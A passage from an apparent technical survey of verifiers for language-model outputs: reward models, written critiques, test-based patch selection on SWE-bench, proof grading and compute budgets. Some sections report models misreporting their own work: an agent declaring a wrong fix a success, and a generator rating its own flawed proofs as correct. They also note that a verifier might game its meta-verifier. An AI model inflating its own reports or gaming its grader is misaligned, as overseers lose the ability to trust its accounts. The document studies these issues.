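The 7B version of AceCodeRM chose the correct program 82.5% of the time on this benchmark and 54.0% of the time on the program pairs in *CodeJudgeBench*. A bug that a person made, or one inserted on purpose, may be much easier to recognize in a single pass than an error that a strong model made when solving a contest problem. Similarly, Paul and colleagues report that most scorers in their experiments couldn't tell a correct program from one that passed most of its tests.

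A long-reasoning verifier that reads both programs does much better on this benchmark than verifiers that rate them separately. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' best 14B verifier scored 85.3% across all criteria, compared with 71.7% for Nemotron GenRM, 79.1% for CodeScaler and 91.2% for the 14B version of Themis-RM. Their verifier was trained only on contest problems and only for correctness, so its gap with Themis-RM may be due more to training data than to design. On the code part of RM-Bench, it scored 80.8% and CodeScaler scored 76.9%.

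The results suggest that scalar scorers can be very good at catching familiar kinds of bugs, and that long reasoning helps most with subtle errors in contest programs. A short critique seems to add little over a single pass. The results don't show which design is better overall.

### Running tests instead

Running a program gives direct evidence about what it does, and comments or confident explanations can't change the result. If thorough tests exist, a learned verifier adds little information about correctness.

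Such tests are often missing. Paul and colleagues point out that language models can write tests, but that these are often brittle or wrong. Running tests also requires self-contained code, while most real code depends on other files and packages. Even good tests can miss a program that mishandles inputs the problem rules out.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a scalar scorer of the same name with CURE, a method that uses tests written by a model. CURE had the generator write eight tests for each problem and chose the program that passed the most. With eight candidates per problem, CodeScaler did about as well as CURE across four collections of programming problems. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose a program, while CURE took 3.20 seconds to write and run its tests. The older scalar scorers tested were about three points less accurate than CodeScaler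 on average.

CodeScaler still depends on tests, but only in training. Zhu and colleagues used 24,000 problems with verified tests and collected programs that a model wrote while learning to solve them. Programs that passed every test became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples. They also paired problems with programs written for other problems and labeled these pairs as wrong, so that the scorer would have to use the problem statement.

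On programs from this training run, CodeScaler ranked a random correct program above a random wrong one 87.9% of the time. Its top choice in each group was correct 79.8% of the time. These figures probably overstate its accuracy a little, because it learned from programs from the same source.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser label that counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests, which would make the price function a positive example. Best-of-8 accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 42.4%. When they used the scorer as a reward for training a generator, the generator's average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 37.9%. The generator got worse on short Python problems but better on two sets of contest problems. The strict label looks safer, though the evidence is weak.

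An 8-billion-parameter generator solved 37.0% of problems after training with test results as the reward and 38.6% after training with CodeScaler's scores. A 14-billion-parameter generator solved 39.1% and 43.4%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues think the scorer helps because it gives graded scores, while a test suite gives only pass or fail. But the scorer has to be good. The 8B generator did worse with two other scorers than with tests, solving 33.2% of problems with AceCodeRM and 29.3% with an 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer.

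Unlike tests, which automatically reject code that doesn't run, a scalar scorer may give a high score to a plausible program with broken syntax. The system therefore checks the syntax first and gives invalid code a reward of zero, below the score of any valid program.

### Fixing bugs in real software projects

A contest program fits on a page, but a fix to a real project may involve many files. The usual benchmark for such fixes is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from GitHub projects. An agent, a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands, tries to resolve each issue. A candidate solution consists of a patch (a set of edits) and the record of everything the agent did to produce it.

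Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, had a 32-billion-parameter agent make 26 attempts at each issue. Its single-attempt success rate was 34.4%, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of issues. They compared two ways of choosing a patch:

- A 14-billion-parameter direct verifier read the issue, the patch and the agent's record and gave a probability of "Yes". It chose a correct patch for 42.8% of issues.
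- A testing agent wrote new tests for the issue, and the system also ran the project's existing tests to check that the patch broke nothing. This chose a correct patch for 43.7%.

Combining the two raised the result to 51.0%. For patch k, the combined score is

score(k) = v(k) + t(k), if v(k) is among the n highest verifier scores

where v(k) is the verifier's probability, between 0 and 1, and t(k) is the number of new tests the patch passes. All other patches are out. The system also removes patches that do worse than the others on the existing tests. Since one more passed test is worth at least as much as the whole range of v, the verifier can only break ties among the patches that remain.

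Suppose three patches pass 8, 8 and 9 tests, and the verifier scores them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. With n = 2, only the two patches with the highest verifier scores remain, and the first wins with a total of 8.9 (8 tests plus 0.9). Without the cutoff, the third would win with 9.05.

Combining the two methods helps because they fail in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and wrong patches, so ties were common. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct patch because they had bugs of their own. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. Dropping the patches that the verifier ranked low makes such tests less likely to cause a wrong patch to be selected, and this step accounted for 1.2 points of the final result.

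The direct verifier had a different weakness. It seemed to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In one example, it accepted a wrong patch while giving most attention to passages in which the agent declared the fix a success. When Jain and colleagues retrained the verifier on the patch alone, its selection accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. When they removed only the agent's thoughts, it fell only to 41.4%. So although the agent's claims can mislead the verifier, most of the benefit of seeing the agent's record seems to come from its other contents, such as the commands the agent ran and their output.

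### Better verifiers for long records

An earlier project, SWE-Gym, used a similar Yes-or-No verifier to raise its agent's score from 20.6% with one attempt to 32.0% with 16. Such gains can disappear with a stronger agent. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared several verifiers on 32 attempts per issue by two versions of the coding model Qwen3-Coder. Of these verifiers, Agentless chooses patches by running tests, and DeepSWE has both a test-based and a direct version.

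| Method of choosing | Kind | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | Direct verifier | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE | Direct verifier | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Direct verifier | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger agent, three of the four older methods did worse than taking a single attempt. SWE-RM gained 7.6 points, partly because it can read the whole record of an attempt. A verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts and reached 67.4%, while one with room for 256,000 tokens could score all of them and reached 74.4%.

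The amount of training data also mattered. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to wrong patches occasionally getting very high scores, which also hurts scalar scorers in large pools of math solutions.

They also found that selection accuracy was a poor guide to how well a verifier would work as a training reward. Two early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The failed verifier was worse at separating successful from unsuccessful attempts across all issues, and its scores were much less reliable as probabilities. Best-of-n selection can hide both faults because it only compares attempts at the same issue.

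For the final training runs, Shum and colleagues combined the verifier's score s, from 0 to 1, with the result of the tests:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A patch that fails the tests can score at most 1, and one that passes scores at least 1. The tests therefore sort attempts into passing and failing groups, and the verifier grades the attempts within each group. An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone.

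SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-RM all use direct verifiers. Their success shows that a single pass over a long record can be useful, especially alongside tests, but it doesn't show whether a written check would find more bugs.

### Why gains in code have been smaller than in math

Toshniwal and colleagues found that training a small model to choose among candidates helped less on code than on math, and they give two reasons. Labels from tests are noisier than labels from comparing final answers, since a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests and a correct one can fail because of its formatting or running time. A verifier also has more to check in a program, including its algorithm, its handling of unusual inputs and its speed.

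Neither reason severely limits what a verifier can do. Training the same selector on math problems raised its accuracy on code almost as much as training it on code did, which suggests that it partly lacked general skill at comparing solutions. The 14B long-reasoning verifier in *Aletheia* also captured most of the possible gain on LiveCodeBench. However, the generator in that test was weak and produced a correct program for only about a quarter of the problems, presumably the easier ones. The pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro are a harder test, and even the best judge in *CodeJudgeBench* chose the wrong program from them more than a quarter of the time.

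## When the written critique is itself wrong

The judges in *CodeJudgeBench* reasoned in writing before they chose a program, so their wrong choices came with written arguments. In its critique, a verifier can accept a wrong step, often by following the solution's own reasoning. It can also reject a correct solution over an error that isn't there, or reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason, so that the verdict is right but the explanation is useless.

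*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of these happens with written proofs. It used 888 proofs by language models, on problems ranging from undergraduate exams to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training judged each proof and noted where it failed. Verifiers then judged the same proofs, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared their critiques with the experts' notes. This comparison is much easier than judging a proof unaided, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

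| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed.

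*Hard2Verify* describes a typical false pass. In a solution to an olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. (x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials.) The verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. The errors it reported were mostly real features of the proof that didn't matter, often a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation.

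On average, the eleven verifiers rejected 57.5% of invalid proofs, but only 45.2% for reasons that matched the experts'. About one in five correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Such a rejection is as useful as any other in best-of-n, but anyone who used the critique to repair the proof could end up working on the wrong step.

### How difficulty and model strength affect detection

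Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 2,347 math problems and judge one another's solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

The verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions on harder problems, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to write their own solution and compare it with the candidate. When that solution is wrong, the verifier may reject a correct candidate for disagreeing with it. In the hard set, 39.1% of all rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake of this kind.

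The generator's strength mainly affected false passes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a strong generator can make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by about 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

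Stronger verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard math problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65%, where guessing would get 50%. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference when the generator was strong, but it helped a weak generator much more. On 181 fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

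Most of these models are small or old by now. *Hard2Verify* used solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by three of the strongest models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it was false, was not justified well enough or depended on an earlier mistake.

The scores below are calculated like ProcessBench's F1, so accepting everything scores 0.

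| Verifier | Kind | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written critique | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written critique | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Written critique | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Written critique | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Written critique | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Written critique | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
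| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scalar step scorer | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The weaker verifiers failed even though they wrote critiques, because they marked nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on the same task here. The scalar scorer also fell, from 78.3 to 37.3, but it still beat both of the older general models that wrote critiques.

Asking verifiers to judge every step, instead of just finding the first error, helped the strongest ones. GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. But Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

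*Hard2Verify* also reports that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and takes this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this test is easy to pass, because a model that marked all of its own steps as correct would score the same on both measures, and any skill at finding errors would put its judging score ahead.

Models seem to have particular trouble catching mistakes like their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Using a verifier from a different family brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought the smallest.

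This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work while solving. A keyword search found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses a mistake during this first check, it will probably miss it again. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so they may have been more subtle.

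### Checking a solution or solving the problem again

Suppose a verifier ignores the candidate's reasoning, solves the problem itself and accepts the candidate only if the final answers match. Let s be the chance that it solves the problem, and m the chance that its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong. It then accepts correct and wrong solutions at these rates:

t = s

f = (1 − s)m

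If m is 0.2, a verifier that solves 90% of problems accepts 90% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If it solves only 30%, it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 14% of wrong ones. On hard problems, then, the verifier's errors are mostly rejections of correct solutions, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found.

The other main result is hard to explain if verifiers only re-solve problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. To do that by re-solving alone, it would have had to fail on at least 83% of these problems and almost always reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B. It seems more likely that it read the solutions and judged their reasoning to be sound. Verifiers probably both re-solve problems and assess the written solution.

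*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two in multiple-choice questions about long videos. A generator answers each question eight times, and a second model watches the video again and picks an answer. If the second model does well, it may have judged the candidates well, or it may just be better at answering the questions. The paper uses two controls:

- A pick counts only if it is one of the generator's answers. Otherwise, a verifier could get credit for selection by giving a correct answer that no candidate had.
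- The same verifier also answers every question without seeing the candidates. The difference between its two accuracies is the selection increment:

selection increment = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy when answering alone

On the TempCompass questions, the verifier Muse Spark 1.1 beat majority vote by 7.9 points. This gain doesn't show that it selected well, because its selection increment was −1.1 points, meaning it would have done slightly better without the candidates.

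A poor verifier can also have a large increment. On Video-Holmes, a harder set, Phi-3.5-Vision scored 32.5% alone and 51.8% with the candidates, still below the 58.9% from majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much smaller increment, from 54.1% to 62.0%, but beat the vote. Because a verifier can get a large increment by copying the most common candidate, the increment measures how much the candidates helped, not whether the verifier checked them.

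Under the first control, strict scoring, the largest lead over majority vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The nearest equivalent in math is an experiment in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which language models judged 2,000 answers with and without the official answer. Half of the answers were correct, and just over half were to math problems. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time with the official answer and 78.9% without it. For most of the other strong judges, accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points. Comparing an answer with the official one is therefore easier than judging it without one, and a verifier that re-solves problems will be limited mainly by its own solving ability. The experiment doesn't show how the judges reached their verdicts without the official answer. A closer math equivalent would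 give the verifier the same problems with and without the candidates, as the video experiment did.

If a verifier solves problems better than the generator does, using the verifier's own answers may be simpler than having it choose among the generator's. If it can't solve the problem, relying on its own answer can make its judgments worse. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answer first and use their answer as a reference, and warns that a judge confident in a wrong answer will penalize correct ones. It recommends the method only for judges that are usually right in the subject.

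A verifier can make some checks without solving the whole problem. In the earlier reciprocal problem, for example, substitution would have exposed the wrong answer. In one prompt, Zhang, Fu and colleagues told the verifier to make checks like this, such as testing proposed roots and edge cases, and not to write a new solution. A failed check is strong evidence against a solution even if the verifier can't solve the problem. Approval is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct, because the verifier may have missed an error.

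### Rewarding correct verdicts

The main response to these failures is to train verifiers to check better, using reinforcement learning. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, treat verification as a true-or-false problem with a known answer. Their training works as follows:

1. A reasoning model writes 16 solutions to each competition problem, and a program labels each one by its final answer.
2. The researchers remove problems on which all the solutions were correct or all were wrong.
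3. The verifier reads a problem and one solution, reasons at length, and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.
4. It receives a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

If the verifier is right with probability q, its average reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so guessing at random between two verdicts earns zero on average. Nobody has to write example critiques, and the verifier can learn whatever way of checking leads to correct verdicts.

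The second step stops the verifier from relying on a problem's difficulty to judge its solutions. If every solution to an easy problem were correct and every solution to a hard one wrong, the verifier could earn full reward from difficulty alone. When the same problem has both correct and wrong solutions, the verifier has to tell them apart. Training without this filter gave clearly worse results.

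Accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and the verifier's responses got much longer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.9%. Critique voting, with up to 64 checks per solution, raised the verifier's accuracy to about 97.5%. Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to decide which version of the model to keep, so AIME 2025 is the less biased test. On AIME 2025, the verifier's accuracy with voting was about 96.0%, and o1-mini scored 75.3%.

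The trained verifier, Heimdall, checks the same claim in two ways. One problem defines a sequence of fractions by x₁ = 25/11 and xₖ₊₁ = (xₖ + 1/xₖ − 1)/3. The solution writes each term as a/b and gives the next numerator as a² + b² − ab and the next denominator as 3ab. Heimdall derives these formulas from the definition, then tests them on actual terms, such as the second term, 471/825. The test can catch a mistake that Heimdall would miss when rereading the algebra.

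To choose a final answer, Shi and Jin average the verdicts on all solutions that reach it, then subtract a penalty for answers with few checks:

score(a) = r(a) − α ln(NM) / (Nₐ M + 1)

Here r(a) is the average verdict for answer a, N is the number of solutions, M is the number of checks per solution and Nₐ is the number of solutions that reach a. With α set to 0.1, 64 solutions and one check per solution, an answer that appears once and passes scores 0.79. An answer that appears 30 times and passes 85% of its checks scores 0.84 and wins, so a single false pass is less likely to decide the result.

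With 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, this method solved 83.3% of AIME 2025, compared with 70% for majority vote and 93.3% for a perfect selector. It solved three fewer problems than the perfect selector, and all three required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the underlying model. So training on verdicts made much better use of the model's abilities but didn't fix its weaknesses.

Shi and Jin also tried the verifier on ten olympiad proofs, although it had been trained only on problems with final answers. Experts agreed with nine of its verdicts. It accepted both correct proofs and found problems in seven of the eight flawed ones. This breakdown is better evidence than the total, because rejecting every proof would have scored eight.

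### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

Heimdall's reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose a proof fails because its third lemma is false. The verifier earns +1 for rejecting the proof, whether its critique identifies that flaw or an imaginary error in the first lemma. Training therefore does not directly favor critiques that identify the real flaw. Inventing an error lowers the reward only when the proof is correct, because the verdict is then wrong.

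Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to fix this. They had experts score model-written proofs of olympiad-style problems as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives its own score s′. If the experts' score is s, its first reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

They then had experts grade the critiques themselves, and used those grades to train a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The full reward multiplies the parts together:

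R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The total reward is the product of R_format, R_score and R_meta. The critique with the imaginary error still gets R_score = 1 for its correct score, but its total reward is 0 if the meta-verifier grades it 0.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. This is encouraging, but the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

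Shao and colleagues found a related problem when one model wrote a proof and judged it in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for both the proof and an honest assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (R_score × R_meta for the self-assessment)

When the response has the right format, a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, while a fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the model accurately identifies the flaws and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

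Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so the same models can also label new proofs. The system collects many critiques of a proof, and for each one that reports a flaw, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the flaw is real. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

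The final model writes proofs, checks them and revises them until one passes all 64 checks or it runs out of attempts. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest on which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's output, but they combine the effects of better checking and better proof writing.

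### Grading written proofs

A proof written in the language Lean needs neither kind of verifier, because a computer checks every step.

Graders of proofs written in ordinary language first have to decide which faults matter. *Hard2Verify* counts an inadequately justified step as wrong, along with everything that depends on it. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, because the first mistake in a proof is often minor. A verifier trained to the *Hard2Verify* standard could look far too strict when judged by Kong and colleagues' standard.

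Kong and colleagues also tested whether rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict helps. They started with Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, and improved it in stages. The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts alone on 94 proofs held out of training. The fourth to sixth rows each add to the row above.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
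|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

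Rewarding the reasons improved the verdicts too, but there were so few proofs that the difference is only two or three rejections. The balance of valid and invalid proofs in the training data mattered more. Most of the difficult proofs that the experts labeled were invalid, so the verifier learned to reject too much. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. This raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs by nearly 25 points and lowered the rejection rate for invalid ones by less than three.

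The trained verifier clearly beat GPT-5.5 on this test. It may have had an advantage, though, because it could have trained on other proofs of the same theorems.

The last stage shows that repeated checks often make the same mistakes. The acceptance rate for valid proofs barely fell with eight checks. If each check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and erred independently, all eight would accept only 19% of them, so the false alarms must mostly recur on the same proofs. False passes also recur, as 15% of invalid proofs passed all eight checks, whereas independent checks would have let almost none through.

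Skill at writing proofs only partly predicts skill at grading them. On 31 problems used for both tasks, the better provers among the eleven models rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones. The correlation between proving skill and overall grading performance was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning or structural errors in its own proofs, but such errors made up 88% of those it missed in other models' proofs.

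## Accuracy at equal computing cost

Shi and Jin's result on AIME 2025 used 256 solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, or 16,384 critiques per problem. A majority vote over the same 256 solutions needs no critiques. Giving every verifier the same solutions is a good way to compare how well they judge, but it favors critiques when computing is limited, because the computing used to write them could have gone toward generating more solutions.

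Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put candidates and critiques on one scale. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for each token it writes. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a critique takes T_V, then S candidates with V critiques each cost 2P(T_S S + T_V S V). Dividing by the cost of one solution gives

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ = T_V / T_S is the length of a critique relative to a solution. Majority vote has V = 0, so its cost is just S. With 32 candidates, 32 critiques of each and λ = 2, the cost is 32 × (1 + 64) = 2,080. The same computing would pay for 2,080 solutions without critiques.

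The formula assumes that the solutions and critiques come from the same model or from two models of the same size. It also leaves out the compute needed to read a solution before checking it, which adds little when each solution gets many critiques.

On this scale, Zhang and colleagues' 6.4-fold reduction in solutions comes with an increase in total computation. If a critique is as long as a solution, five candidates with 32 critiques each take as much computation as 5 × 33 = 165 solutions, about five times the 32 solutions the scalar scorer needed. The true ratio was probably lower, since their critic was a small Gemma model and their generator was Gemini.

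### How much computing critiques need to beat the vote

Singhi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on critiques by GPT-4o, wrote up to 32 critiques of each solution. They set λ to 2 based on the ratio of the token limits, 2,048 for the critic and 1,024 for the generator, rather than on measured lengths.

With 32 critiques per solution, best-of-n matched majority vote using a quarter as many solutions. But each solution required 65 times as much compute, so best-of-n used about 16 times as much in total. Even when the number of critiques could vary, the critic needed 8 times the compute to match the vote.

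The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and beyond that only critiques could raise accuracy. They eventually beat the vote's best result by 3.8 points, using 128 times as much compute. That is about the compute used by the largest setting in the experiment, 256 solutions with 32 critiques each. This setting takes as much compute as generating 16,640 solutions, or 130 times as much as generating 128.

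The pattern was the same for other models and tests, but the numbers were very different. Fine-tuned critics checked the two smaller generators' solutions, while the two larger generators checked their own using only a prompt.

| Generator | Test set | Compute to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
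| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |

Critiques helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, they improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. If the vote solved 40% of those problems, for example, a 30% improvement would mean that critiques solved 52%. This fits the earlier finding that a verifier is most useful where the generator is usually wrong but occasionally right.

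The compute needed depends heavily on the quality of the critic. The fine-tuned Llama critic needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same accuracy. Good results usually required at least 32 critiques per candidate, and Singhi and colleagues suspect that this is because single critiques were noisy. A more accurate critic would need fewer, so these multiples mostly reflect how accurate critics were in early 2025.

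Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to split a computing budget, C, between candidate solutions and critiques. For the Llama model on MATH, the best number of candidates grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per candidate as C^0.39. A budget ten times larger should therefore be used for about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many critiques of each. The candidate exponent was about 1.5 times the critique exponent for this model, 1.6 times for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.3 times for Qwen. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing candidates 1.5 to 2 times faster than critiques. Both have to grow, because extra critiques can't help if no candidate is correct, and extra candidates help little if the critic doesn't identify a correct one.

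### Adding the vote to a score

A scalar scorer uses much less compute than a generative verifier, but on hard contest problems, choosing the solution it scores highest is often less accurate than majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues tested two hybrid methods that combine the scores with the vote. Both group the candidate solutions by final answer, then choose an answer instead of a single solution.

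Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach answer a:

W(a) = Σ r(sᵢ), summed over the solutions with answer a

The scores must not be negative, or an answer could lose by having more solutions. Pessimistic verification is the rule that Shi and Jin used with Heimdall, an average score minus a penalty for answers with few solutions, here with one score per candidate:

score(a) = r̄(a) − α ln N / (nₐ + 1)

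Here r̄(a) is the average score of the solutions with answer a, nₐ is the number of those solutions, and N is the total number of candidates. The rule picks the answer with the highest average score when α is zero and becomes a majority vote when α is very large. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5, which worked best on their validation problems, whereas Shi and Jin used 0.1. A better verifier needs a smaller penalty because its scores are more reliable.

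Suppose a generator writes five solutions to the cable problem, where the correct saving is $34, and a scalar scorer rates them as follows:

| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | 0.90 |
| 2 | $42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | $42 | 0.10 |
| 4 | $34 | 0.80 |
| 5 | $34 | 0.70 |

Best-of-n picks candidate 1, whose answer of $42 is wrong. Majority vote also picks $42, by three votes to two. Weighted voting picks the right answer, $34, with a total of 1.50 against 1.10 for $42. Pessimistic verification also picks $34, which scores 0.75 − 0.27 = 0.48 against 0.37 − 0.20 = 0.17 for $42. The scorer overrated one wrong solution and the generator repeated one mistake, but neither error was large enough to make weighted voting or pessimistic verification pick $42.

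Weighted voting can also reject a correct answer that best-of-n would pick. Suppose four solutions reach $42 with scores of 0.30 each, and one reaches the correct answer, $34, with a score of 0.90. The totals are 1.20 and 0.90, so $42 wins. Pessimistic verification picks $34 (0.50 to 0.14) because it doesn't add up the low scores. The weighted vote that Kim and colleagues describe failed in this way.

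### A small scorer against a large critic

Montgomery and colleagues compared these hybrids with a critic at equal compute. The generator was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the scalar scorer had 1.5 billion parameters. With 32 candidates per problem, the results on AIME 2025 and on LiveBench Math, another collection of math problems, were:

| Method | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math |
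|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Scalar scorer, best-of-32 | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Pessimistic verification | 69.1% | 67.8% |

Pessimistic verification beat the vote by 2.5 points on AIME but by less than one point on LiveBench Math.

The improvement took only 2.0% more computation. Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and scoring them took another 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Critiquing each solution once with Heimdall, a critic with 32 billion parameters, took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 76 times as much as scoring and over 50% more than writing the solutions.

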